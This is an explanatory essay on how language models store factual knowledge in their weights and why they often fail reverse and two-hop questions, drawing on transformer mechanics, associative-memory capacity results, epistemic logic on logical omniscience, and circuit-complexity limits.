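# How language models store knowledge, and why they do not see everything that follows from it

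## What a language model is trained to do, and what it means for it to know something

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by running the network over an enormous body of text and correcting its predictions. This training stores a great deal of information about the world in the weights, so a finished model can complete sentences about novelists, rivers and chemical reactions without consulting any source.

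It is less clear how far that resembles knowing things. Suppose one document in the training text contains the sentence "Ada's mother is Beth" and another, unrelated document contains "Beth was born in Cork". The forward question, "Who is Ada's mother?", follows the order of the first sentence. The reverse question, "Whose mother is Beth?", tests the same fact in the opposite order (assume Ada is an only child, so there is only one answer). The two-hop question, "Where was Ada's mother born?", requires both facts but doesn't mention Beth, the bridge between them. A person who remembers both sentences can usually answer all three questions, but a language model may answer only the first.

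The evidence therefore needs to show how a model stores what it has learned, and which consequences of that knowledge it can use without more training and without writing out intermediate steps.

### Learning by prediction

Models process text as tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that are either whole words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, set out the training procedure. At each position the model receives the true text so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Averaged over a text of $T$ predictions, with $w_t$ for the token at position $t$, it is

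$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t).$$

The loss at a position is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

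Facts enter the weights this way along with everything else, since the loss is computed the same way for a fact as for a habit of phrasing. One of the textbook's examples is a sentence that ends by naming the author of "A Room of One's Own". To predict "Virginia Woolf", the weights have to link the earlier words to that name. The same training teaches a model that the square root of 4 is 2 and, if the corpus often continues "The professor said that" with "he", that professors are men.

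In the running example, the loss includes a term for "Beth" after "Ada's mother is". It includes a term for "Ada" after "Beth is the mother of" only if some training text runs in that order, and a term for "Cork" after "Ada's mother was born in" only if some text states it. Even without those terms, training could raise both probabilities, because every prediction uses the same weights and a change made for one sentence affects others. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and by how much.

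Pretraining is the long first stage of training. It uses large corpora. Jurafsky and Martin mention C4, with 156 billion tokens of English, and Dolma, with three trillion. Two shorter stages usually follow. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment trains it towards responses that people prefer. Fine-tuning is the general term for continuing to train a finished model on new data. An experimenter can use it to teach an existing model that Ada's mother is Beth.

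Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes only the context and the activations, the temporary values the network computes from that context. Unlike training, it leaves the weights as they were. If both sentences about Ada and Beth are in the prompt, the two-hop question tests reading comprehension. The question is harder when the model saw the sentences only in training, perhaps thousands of documents apart, and the prompt contains only the question.

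### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the design as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Given the prompt "Ada's mother is", the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers from a learned table, and adds information about the token's position. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token.

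From there on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another. For position $i$, it computes a weighted sum $\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$ and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the two positions match by a learned measure. The sum includes only the current and earlier positions, so information never moves from right to left. The vector at "is" begins as little more than an embedding of "is", so any information about Ada has to reach it through attention.

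The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x\cdot k_u)\,v_u,$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $g$ a simple non-linear function. Each $k_u$ acts as a pattern detector: the better it matches $x$, the more of the vector $v_u$ goes into the stream. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 to read this as a memory of keys and values, and the reading makes feed-forward layers a main candidate for where facts sit. A key that responds to Ada together with motherhood could, for instance, have a value that favours "Beth". The equation permits such an arrangement. It takes experiments on trained models to find out whether they use it.

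After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Ferrando and colleagues point out that because the stream is a sum, one can also split the logits into the contributions of each component. A researcher who accounts for the rescaling can then work out how much one layer added to the score for "Beth".

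### One forward pass or many

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces one prediction. The number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same limited depth of computation for predicting a hard token as for an easy one. To answer the two-hop question immediately, the model must get from Ada to Beth and then from Beth to Cork within a single forward pass.

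The model produces longer outputs by generating a token, appending it to the context and running again. This gives it a second way to answer. If it first writes "Ada's mother is Beth", Beth's name becomes part of the input to the next pass, and the remaining question is about a single fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "thinking" for this written reasoning, both the steps a model writes when a user asks for them (chain-of-thought prompting) and the separate reasoning that newer models generate by default before they answer. A model may have the necessary facts and answer correctly with written reasoning, yet be unable to reach the answer in a single forward pass.

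### Stored, recalled, derived

When we say that a person knows who Ada's mother is, we usually mean that they can answer however the question is asked, and that they will also see what follows from the answer. For language models, it helps to separate these abilities. A stored fact is one that the model can reproduce in at least one setting, such as when the prompt uses the wording from training. A recalled fact is a stored fact that the model produces when the question comes in new wording or from another direction. A derived consequence is a statement that follows from stored facts but did not occur in the training text. For example, "Ada's mother was born in Cork" follows from "Ada's mother is Beth" and "Beth was born in Cork".

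Calderon and colleagues turn the first two into measurements. For each fact $f$, taken from Wikipedia, they build a set of tasks $E_f$ that recreate its original surroundings: the source text up to the point where the answer would appear, followed either by nothing or by a direct question. A second set, $Q_f$, holds four free-standing questions, two forward and two reverse. The model gives eight responses to each, and $g(q)$ is the share of correct ones among those that a grader can mark right or wrong. The model *encodes* the fact if

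$$\exists\, q\in E_f:\ g(q)>0.5,$$

and *knows* it if

$$\forall\, q\in Q_f:\ g(q)>0.5.$$

A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds once in a familiar setting, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four questions. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played and yet fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The test for storage excludes written reasoning, because a model that reasons might work the answer out from other facts, and the test would then wrongly count that answer as stored.

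Psychologists drew a similar distinction for people much earlier. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966), subjects learned lists of up to 48 words that belonged to named categories. Subjects given the category names as cues recalled more words than those without cues, so the uncued subjects probably still had many of the words they failed to produce in memory. Koriat (2000) gives an everyday example in which someone who cannot recall an acquaintance's name may recall it later or recognise it in a list. The similarity is in behaviour and does not imply a shared mechanism.

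The reverse question is near the border between recall and derivation. Calderon and colleagues count it as a test of recall. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) lists it as "inverse search", one of four knowledge manipulation tasks, along with retrieval, classification (was this person born in an even month?) and comparison (which of two people went to the better university?). Counting it as recall is more convenient, since "Ada's mother is Beth" and "Beth is Ada's mother" assert the same relation between the same two people. The two-hop question counts as derivation under either scheme because it needs a second fact.

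A single test score doesn't show why a model got a question wrong, and different causes need different remedies. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Dublin" to the two-hop question. It may never have stored Beth's birthplace, it may have stored it but be unable to recall it when asked, or it may recall each fact separately but fail to combine them.

Correct answers are ambiguous too. "Cork" could come from combining the two facts, from a web page that states where Ada's mother was born, or from a guess, if most people in the surrounding text come from Cork. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of asking whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. A model could derive the answer from "Biden was born in 1942" and the fact that 1942 is even. It could also have seen the question, or an equivalent one, in text from the internet, and nobody can search a web-sized corpus for every possible paraphrase.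 Allen-Zhu and Li therefore train models on biographies of invented people, so that they know exactly which statements the text contains. Researchers can use ordinary facts to test the models that people actually use, but this leaves some doubt about where a right answer came from.

### Recall by association

A database can answer all of the questions about Ada. One table has a row with Ada and her mother, Beth, and another has a row with Beth and her birthplace. The software can search the first table by child or by mother, and it can join the two tables on Beth's name. Each fact is stored once, and every query that involves it uses the same record.

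*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a neural network can represent entities. In a local representation, the simplest scheme, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. The network stores an item by changing the strengths of the connections between units so that the pattern can arise again. The pattern does not exist anywhere while it is inactive, and no single place holds a given item because each connection helps to store many patterns.

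Such a network retrieves an item from part of its content. An ordinary computer needs the item's address, or an index prepared in advance for the descriptions people will use. The network takes a partial description (Hinton and colleagues give the example "actor, intelligent, politician") and settles into the stored pattern that fits best, even when part of the description is wrong. A memory that returns an item in response to a linked cue is called an associative memory. In a transformer, the elementary step of this kind is multiplying a cue vector by a weight matrix, and the way next-token training writes associations into such matrices has its own mathematical description. A network that completes patterns can in principle go from any part of an item to the rest, but this is not guaranteed with a matrix that the forward pass always applies in the same direction, which matters for the reverse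 question.

Distributed storage has side effects, some of them useful. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change also affects every similar pattern, so its estimate that gorillas like onions rises without any text about gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the estimate falls again. A local scheme would need an extra mechanism to do this. Training can therefore build in expectations that no sentence stated. In this example, though, the network generalises from resemblance, and its guess about gorillas is reasonable but might be false. The conclusion that Ada's mother was born in Cork, by contrast, follows strictly from the two sentences, whether or not Ada and Beth resemble each other.

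Hinton and colleagues also argue that such a memory has no sharp boundary between remembering and plausible reconstruction, because in both cases the memory settles on a pattern that fits the cue. They were writing about human memory and about small networks that settle into stable states, which a transformer's forward pass does not do. Their account still offers an alternative to thinking of a model as a filing cabinet. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from their tests of inverse search that language models "cannot be used as databases".

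A footnote in the 1986 chapter describes a problem similar to the two-hop question. To retrieve John's father, a network must represent John. If John and his father are alternative patterns over the same units, the units cannot hold both at once, so representing John interferes with retrieving his father. For statements such as "chimpanzees like onions", the chapter avoids this problem by giving each role in the relation its own group of units. A transformer has a separate vector for each position, and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, one vector can carry information about several tokens in different subspaces, so a transformer can represent Ada and Beth at the same time. The model still has to retrieve Beth from a question that does not name her, and then use Beth as the cue for Cork.

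## The logical argument that having premises is not having their conclusions

Someone who remembers that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Cork has all the information needed to say where Ada's mother was born. Philosophers have long asked whether that person already knows the answer. The standard formal logic of knowledge implies that they do, and that they also know every other consequence of what they know, however remote.

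### Logical omniscience

Jaakko Hintikka set out the foundations of this logic in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He described what a person knows using possible worlds, the different ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the idea with Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. That makes four possible worlds (hen and dog, hen only, dog only, neither), and the clucking rules out the two without a hen. Zoe knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog because only one of them does.

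Write $Kp$ for "she knows that $p$". It is true when $p$ holds in every world compatible with her information. This definition guarantees an axiom that logicians call K:

$$K(p\rightarrow q)\rightarrow(Kp\rightarrow Kq).$$

If $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" both hold in all the remaining worlds, then $q$ does too. The definition also guarantees that whenever $p$ is a theorem, so is $Kp$, because a theorem holds in every world, including the remaining ones. This rule is called generalization.

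Suppose she knows $p$, and $q$ follows logically from $p$. Then $p\rightarrow q$ is a theorem, and by generalization she knows it. Axiom K turns $K(p\rightarrow q)$ into $Kp\rightarrow Kq$, and since $Kp$ is true, so is $Kq$. The statement $p$ can be any length. If it is the list of axioms of some mathematical theory, she knows everything that anyone could prove from them. She also knows every theorem of the logic itself, since generalization needs no premises. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates the problem into two parts, knowing every necessary truth and knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs (deductive omniscience). The question about Ada's mother belongs to the deductive part.

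Hintikka himself saw that his logic did not match ordinary knowledge. He wrote that a person who knows $p$ "may fail to see that p entails q", especially if the statements are complicated. He first responded by keeping the logic and changing its interpretation. Under this reading, if $q$ follows from what someone knows, then $q$ is "defensible" for her and its denial "indefensible", whether or not she has noticed. Critics replied that this blames the proposition for a failure caused by the person's limited powers of reasoning.

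In the 1970s he tried what he called impossible possible worlds. A person with limited resources may still consider possible a world that contains a contradiction she hasn't spotted, such as one where Ada's mother is Beth, Beth was born in Cork and Ada's mother was born in Dublin. This blocks the derivation, which assumed that the laws of logic hold in every world. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no principle of knowledge survives if all impossible worlds are allowed, so the theory needs further conditions on which ones to allow.

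Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that nobody observes a person's degrees of belief directly. The evidence against omniscience is what people say and do: someone says that she doesn't know the 12th digit of pi, complains about her change after miscounting it, or makes a stupid move in chess. The evidence about language models is of the same kind, since it begins with questions that a model gets wrong despite having the information that settles them.

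### Implicit belief, clutter and access

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, kept Hintikka's logic but applied it to implicit belief rather than belief in the ordinary sense. Implicit belief covers everything that follows from what an agent believes. He gave explicit beliefs, the ones the agent actually holds, a separate logic that does not make the agent omniscient. He had the knowledge bases of AI systems in mind, and he also wanted a logic that was more practical to compute with. In these terms, a model that stores both sentences about Ada and Beth implicitly believes that Ada's mother was born in Cork. This is true because the two sentences entail it, whether or not the model can produce the word "Cork".

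Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that a sensible thinker would not draw most of the conclusions that follow from their beliefs. Logic concerns what follows from what, whereas reasoning is the process of revising one's beliefs. Modus ponens is the rule that $q$ follows from $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$", but someone who believes both premises need not come to believe $q$. Sometimes $q$ is absurd, and the right response is to give up a premise. Often $q$ is true but useless. We all implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and so on, but storing each of these separately would waste a finite mind's capacity. Harman later made this a principle, quoted in *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022): "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities".

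Harman also points out that a conclusion drawn from several uncertain premises can be less probable than any one of them. This applies to language models too. If a model recalls each fact correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it recalls both facts for a two-hop question 81 percent of the time, and all the facts in a chain of ten only 35 percent of the time. Ordinary recall errors alone can therefore explain some failures on long chains.

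Harman also discusses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. The tortoise accepts A and B but won't accept Z, which follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept "if A and B, then Z" as well, but it still won't accept Z. He can keep adding such premises forever without result. On the reading that Harman accepts, the tortoise lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion, and no further premise can supply that. Training a model on the sentence "someone's mother's birthplace is the place where their mother was born" would likewise give it one more sentence to store, but not the mechanism to chain two look-ups.

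Robert Stalnaker attributed the problem to fragmentation, the division of a person's beliefs into several states that guide behaviour on different occasions and need not pool their contents. One state might rule out every possible world in which Ada's mother is not Beth, and another every world in which Beth was not born in Cork, but neither alone rules out a world in which Ada's mother was born in Dublin. Each state can conform to Hintikka's logic even though the person's beliefs as a whole do not. Fragmentation alone cannot explain ignorance of mathematics, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world. Stalnaker proposed that someone who learns a mathematical truth is really learning what a sentence expresses.

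Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use fragmentation to describe what someone can do. They begin with two telephone books that contain the same listings, one sorted by number and the other by name. Only the book sorted by number lets a hacker quickly find out whose number he has. Human memory can be like this too. In their example, when Jack is asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H, but when he is asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say.

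Elga and Rayo argue that no plain statement of what Jack believes will cover both cases. If he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail both. They describe him instead with an access table, which lists the information available to him under each condition that might call it up. A language model that could answer only direct questions about the sentences it had learned would have a table like this:

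| Question put to the model | Information available for the answer |
|---|---|
| Who is Ada's mother? | Ada's mother is Beth |
| Where was Beth born? | Beth was born in Cork |
| Whose mother is Beth? | none |
| Where was Ada's mother born? | none |

The same approach covers some cases of insight. When asked for an English word that ends in "mt", most people need a while to find "dreamt", although they already knew how to spell it. According to Elga and Rayo, they gain no new information when they find it; old information becomes available for a new purpose. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* builds this idea into a theory of rational choice. As a person's attention shifts, successive batches of obvious logical information become available to her, and she can weigh up what to attend to next. On this theory, rationality requires logical competence and some effort to connect one's beliefs,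 but not omniscience.

If every wording of a question gets its own row, an access table only lists behaviour and explains nothing, so Elga and Rayo want rows broad enough to show a pattern. They would attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it, and they don't think access under one condition is enough. Calderon and colleagues' measures of encoding a fact and knowing it are at opposite ends of this scale from narrow to broad access.

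### Does one inner state produce many answers?

Access tables are designed to leave open how a model produces its answers. Two models could have the same table even if one looked up every answer in a single store and the other used a separate mechanism for each question. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a test that distinguishes these cases, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

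Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database has explicit knowledge because it contains an entry that its software looks up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever happens inside it. A system with tacit knowledge has no entry that states the rule, but its inner workings have a structure that matches it. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. First, the inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easily met when they are sentences. Second, one inner component must be responsible for all the answers that depend on the same fact. Third, the inputs that require this component must share a property that activates it.

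The condition about a common component matters most because it distinguishes tacit knowledge from memorisation. A network that answers "Paris" to every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower might have memorised each answer separately, or it might process all the prompts through one component. The answers are the same either way, but changing one component would change every answer if the prompts share it, and only one answer if each was memorised separately. Budding cites experiments by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited facts inside language models and found that the changes carried over to paraphrases. She considers this convincing but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

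Davies himself thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the condition about a common property. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be nothing constant for a shared mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models represent inputs with similar meanings as nearby vectors, which can lead to the same processing. She grants that it is hard to confirm that the processing is identical.

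This reply is harder to defend for the two-hop question than for a paraphrase. "Where was Beth born?" and "Beth's birthplace is" both contain Beth's name, but "Where was Ada's mother born?" doesn't, so there may be nothing in the input that resembles the inputs that retrieve Beth's birthplace. The component that stores the birthplace can help only if an earlier part of the forward pass has produced something close enough to the usual representation of Beth. A model could therefore pass Davies's test for every direct question about Beth and still be unable to answer the question about Ada's mother. The test is always relative to a set of questions, so passing it for paraphrases doesn't show that a fact is available for inference.

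### The cost of drawing every conclusion

The replies so far allow a thinker to miss consequences. A stronger argument, from cost, is that any finite system must. Suppose a model stores a million facts, a modest number for a system trained on trillions of tokens. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{10^6}{2}=\frac{10^6\times 999{,}999}{2}\approx 5\times10^{11},$$

and the number of triples is

$$\binom{10^6}{3}=\frac{10^6\times 999{,}999\times 999{,}998}{6}\approx 1.7\times10^{17}.$$

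Writing one ten-token sentence for each pair would take five trillion tokens, more than the whole Dolma corpus contains. Checking every triple at a rate of a billion a second would take over five years. These figures leave out consequences that need four or more facts, and the endless trivial consequences of a single fact, such as "Ada's mother is Beth or Ada's mother is Carol".

These totals overstate the difficulty because most pairs of facts are unrelated. Ada's mother and the boiling point of ethanol, for example, together imply nothing of interest. Suppose the million facts concern 100,000 entities, with ten facts about each, and every fact links one of these entities to another. Each fact then leads to ten more, which makes ten million two-hop chains. The number grows tenfold with each further step and reaches $10^{13}$ for chains of eight facts. A database could easily list all the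 two-hop chains, but nobody could list all the long ones.

Other consequences take a great deal of computation to reach, even though they follow from very few premises. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, and the product determines the two factors, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical time. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and, together with the position on the board, determine which moves are best, yet nobody has worked out the best opening move. Better storage would not remove the need for this computation.

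### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Because a model has a fixed number of layers, a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, work out what follows from this by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute a 0 or a 1 from their inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps it needs if gates work in parallel wherever they can. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least, or at most, a given number of their inputs are 1. The number of gates in these circuits can grow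 no faster than some power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens. The circuits are uniform, meaning that one procedure with very little memory can construct the circuit for every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves the same bound for precision far beyond anything practical, so the limit does not seem to depend on rounding.

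One of the problems that this rules out, Horn-clause satisfiability, is very close to drawing conclusions. A Horn clause is, roughly, a rule such as "if $p$ and $q$, then $r$". To test whether a statement follows from a list of facts and such rules, one can add its denial to the list and check whether everything on the list can still be true together. Most complexity theorists believe that uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. If it is smaller, no transformer of this kind can solve Horn-clause satisfiability or systems of linear equations in one pass for inputs of every length.

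Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to how much of a transformer's work happens in parallel, the same property that makes transformers practical to train on huge corpora. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. They also note that the theorem is asymptotic, so it applies only once inputs are long enough, and a transformer could still solve small cases easily. The theorem concerns exact solutions and does not cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output.

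Written reasoning is that exception. A model with 96 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can perform up to 9,600 layer computations in sequence, and it can write more tokens for a harder problem. In the Horn clause example, the model could list the given facts, find a rule whose conditions are all on the list, add its conclusion, and repeat until nothing new appears. Each round only requires comparing every rule with the list, which suits parallel computation, and the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of different statements in the problem. This shows that a model with suitable weights could solve the problem, but not that training would find those weights. For factoring or chess, the reasoning might have to be impossibly long.

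### Why cost doesn't explain the easy failures

No finite system has enough computation to draw every conclusion from what it has stored, and a single forward pass is limited even more tightly. But this doesn't explain why a model can't say where Ada's mother was born. The question contains both Ada's name and the relation of motherhood, so the model doesn't need to search through $5\times10^{11}$ pairs. It only has to follow one link from Ada to Beth and another from Beth to Cork, and a transformer with dozens of layers has room for two look-ups in a row.

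Complexity theory doesn't explain why models fail two-hop questions either. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, whereas a two-hop question is a short input about a fixed set of facts in the weights. A big enough network could store the answer to every such question. When a model has learned both single facts but fails the two-hop question, as happens in some experiments with invented people, the cause must lie in what the network learned in training. The same applies to the complaint that models make few discoveries given how much they know. The computation required may explain why a model misses a combination of eight facts, but hardly why it misses a combination of two.

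Training could in principle get around the limits of a single pass by computing consequences in advance. Gradient descent makes many updates in sequence, each starting from the weights the last one left, so its total computation isn't limited to the depth of one pass. It could store "Cork" in the weights before anyone asks the question about Ada's mother.

Training could store conclusions along with their premises, but next-token training favours only changes that improve the prediction of its text. Suppose that one sentence in a corpus of three trillion tokens states where Ada's mother was born. If training raises the probability of "Cork" in that sentence from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss at that token falls by 4.5, and the average loss falls by about $1.5\times10^{-12}$. Reducing the loss by 0.01 on a habit of phrasing that affects one token in twenty lowers the average by $5\times10^{-4}$, over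 300 million times as much. If no sentence in the corpus states the birthplace, the direct gain from storing it is zero. The effect resembles Harman's rule against clutter, except that the standard is how often a consequence helps to predict text. A consequence can matter a great deal to someone even if it has never appeared in print.

The objection is stronger if it is about a general method instead of separate answers. People write down some consequences of what they know, so a corpus may contain many sentences about the birthplaces of people's mothers, the capitals of authors' home countries and so on. A mechanism that performs two look-ups in a row would help to predict all of these sentences, and it would also work for Ada, about whom nobody wrote such a sentence. But training can also lower the loss on those sentences by storing each one as a separate fact, which would not help with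 Ada.

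## How next-token training writes associations into the weights

When training reaches the text "Ada's mother is Beth", gradient descent changes the weights slightly to raise the probability of "Beth" after "Ada's mother is". The form of this change determines what kind of memory the weights become, and we can derive that form exactly for a single matrix.

### What one gradient step does

Leave out the normalisation, and write $h$ for the final vector of the forward pass, $W$ for the output matrix, which has one row for each token, and $q$ for the probabilities that come from the logits $Wh$. If the next token is $y$, the loss is $-\log q_y$. Its derivative with respect to the logits is $q-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the place for $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The derivative with respect to $W$ is therefore $(q-e_y)h^\top$, and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the opposite way:

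$$W \leftarrow W+\eta\,(e_y-q)\,h^\top.$$

The product of a column vector and a row vector is a matrix, called an outer product, so a single example can change every entry of $W$. The update adds a multiple of $h$ to the row for "Beth". It also subtracts a multiple of $h$ from every other row, in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. In effect, the step writes an association from the cue $h$ to the continuation $y$.

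Suppose the vocabulary has only four names and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. Then $e_y-q$ is 0.75 for "Beth" and −0.25 for each of the others. With $\eta=1$ and an $h$ of length 1, the step raises the probability of "Beth" from 0.25 to 0.48. The next step is smaller because the error is smaller, and training on a fact the model already predicts well hardly changes the weights.

The same step also changes the logits for any other prompt, with vector $h'$, by $\eta(e_y-q)(h\cdot h')$. The dot product $h\cdot h'$ measures the overlap between the two vectors. If a rewording of the question produces a vector of length 1 whose overlap with $h$ is 0.9, its logits change by 90 percent as much. The logits for a prompt whose vector is at right angles to $h$ don't change. Overlap of this kind is why Hinton and colleagues' network changed its estimate for gorillas when it learned about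 chimpanzees.

Matrices deeper inside the network change in the same way. By the chain rule, each matrix's update is the outer product of its input vector and an error vector, which points in the direction that would lower the loss. This describes one step with the input vector held fixed. In real training, the earlier layers also change, so $h$ changes too.

### A matrix as a memory

Now let training write many such associations into one matrix. Give each fact $i$ a cue vector $u_i$ and a target vector $v_i$, and leave out the correction for wrong guesses. The result is

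$$W=\sum_i v_i u_i^\top.$$

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that a single gradient step produces exactly this sum if the loss simply rewards a high score for each correct pair. The design is much older than transformers: Kohonen described it in 1972 under the name correlation matrix memory. To read the memory, one multiplies it by a cue,

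$$Wu_j=\sum_i v_i\,(u_i\cdot u_j),$$

and picks the target whose vector best matches the result.

If all the cues have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every term but one vanishes and $Wu_j$ is exactly $v_j$. Overlapping cues interfere. Suppose that Carl and Eve are both children of Dora, and that Ada's cue has an overlap of 0.6 with each of theirs. Then

$$Wu_{\text{Ada}}=v_{\text{Beth}}+0.6\,v_{\text{Dora}}+0.6\,v_{\text{Dora}}=v_{\text{Beth}}+1.2\,v_{\text{Dora}}.$$

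If the two mothers' vectors are at right angles, Dora scores 1.2 and Beth scores 1, so the memory returns the wrong mother for Ada although it stored the right one. Ordinary next-token training can correct this. As long as Dora outscores Beth, the term $-q$ in the update subtracts some of Dora's vector each time Ada's sentence is repeated.

### How many associations fit

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ vectors at right angles to each other, so a memory with perfectly clean recall could hold only $d$ facts. If recall can be slightly imperfect, the memory can hold many more by using random vectors, which are nearly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03.

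The score of a wrong target is then a sum of about $n$ small products, one for each stored pair. Each product multiplies an overlap between two cues by an overlap between two targets, so its size is about $1/d$ and its sign is random. The products partly cancel, leaving noise of about $\sqrt{n}/d$, while the right target scores about 1. With $d = 1{,}000$ dimensions and $n = 10{,}000$ pairs, the noise is 0.1. It reaches 1 only at a million pairs, which is $d^2$.

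The right target has to beat every competitor, however, and the largest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ times the typical one. For 10,000 facts it is about 0.43, which is safe. For 100,000 facts it is about 1.5, and some wrong answer usually wins. Setting the largest competitor equal to 1 gives

$$d^2\approx 2n\log n.$$

Nichani and colleagues had proved that a matrix can hold about $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the rough estimate above gives the true limit. For random vectors in high dimensions, if $d^2$ is above $2n\log n$ by any fixed percentage, some matrix retrieves every pair. If $d^2$ is below $2n\log n$ by any fixed percentage, no matrix does, however it is trained. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently predicted the same threshold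 in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics.

The plain sum of outer products falls well short of this limit, since it needs $d^2$ to be about $8n\log n$. In 1,000 dimensions, the formulas allow roughly 13,000 facts for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix. Giorlandino and colleagues attribute the difference to the spread of the right answers' scores. In the plain sum, these scores vary a good deal from fact to fact, and some fall below their strongest competitor. The best matrix brings all of them to nearly the same level, just above what the strongest competitor is likely to reach, and uses no capacity on a larger lead. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large $d$. At the sizes they tested, trained matrices stored more than the formula predicts, and the gap closes slowly as $d$ grows.

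An overloaded matrix loses its facts gradually. Barnfield and colleagues show that when $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, so that perfect retrieval is impossible, the right target can still outrank all but a fraction of its competitors. Later layers could use this partial answer.

A feed-forward layer has more weights than a single $d\times d$ matrix, and it applies a non-linear function between its two halves. Nichani and colleagues prove that its capacity also grows in proportion to its number of parameters, again up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the hidden neurons raise the overlap between cues to a higher power. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed, while a cue's overlap with itself stays at 1, so interference almost disappears. They extend the result to a complete transformer layer that must pick out a subject and a relation from among irrelevant tokens. In this layer,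 either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can hold the facts.

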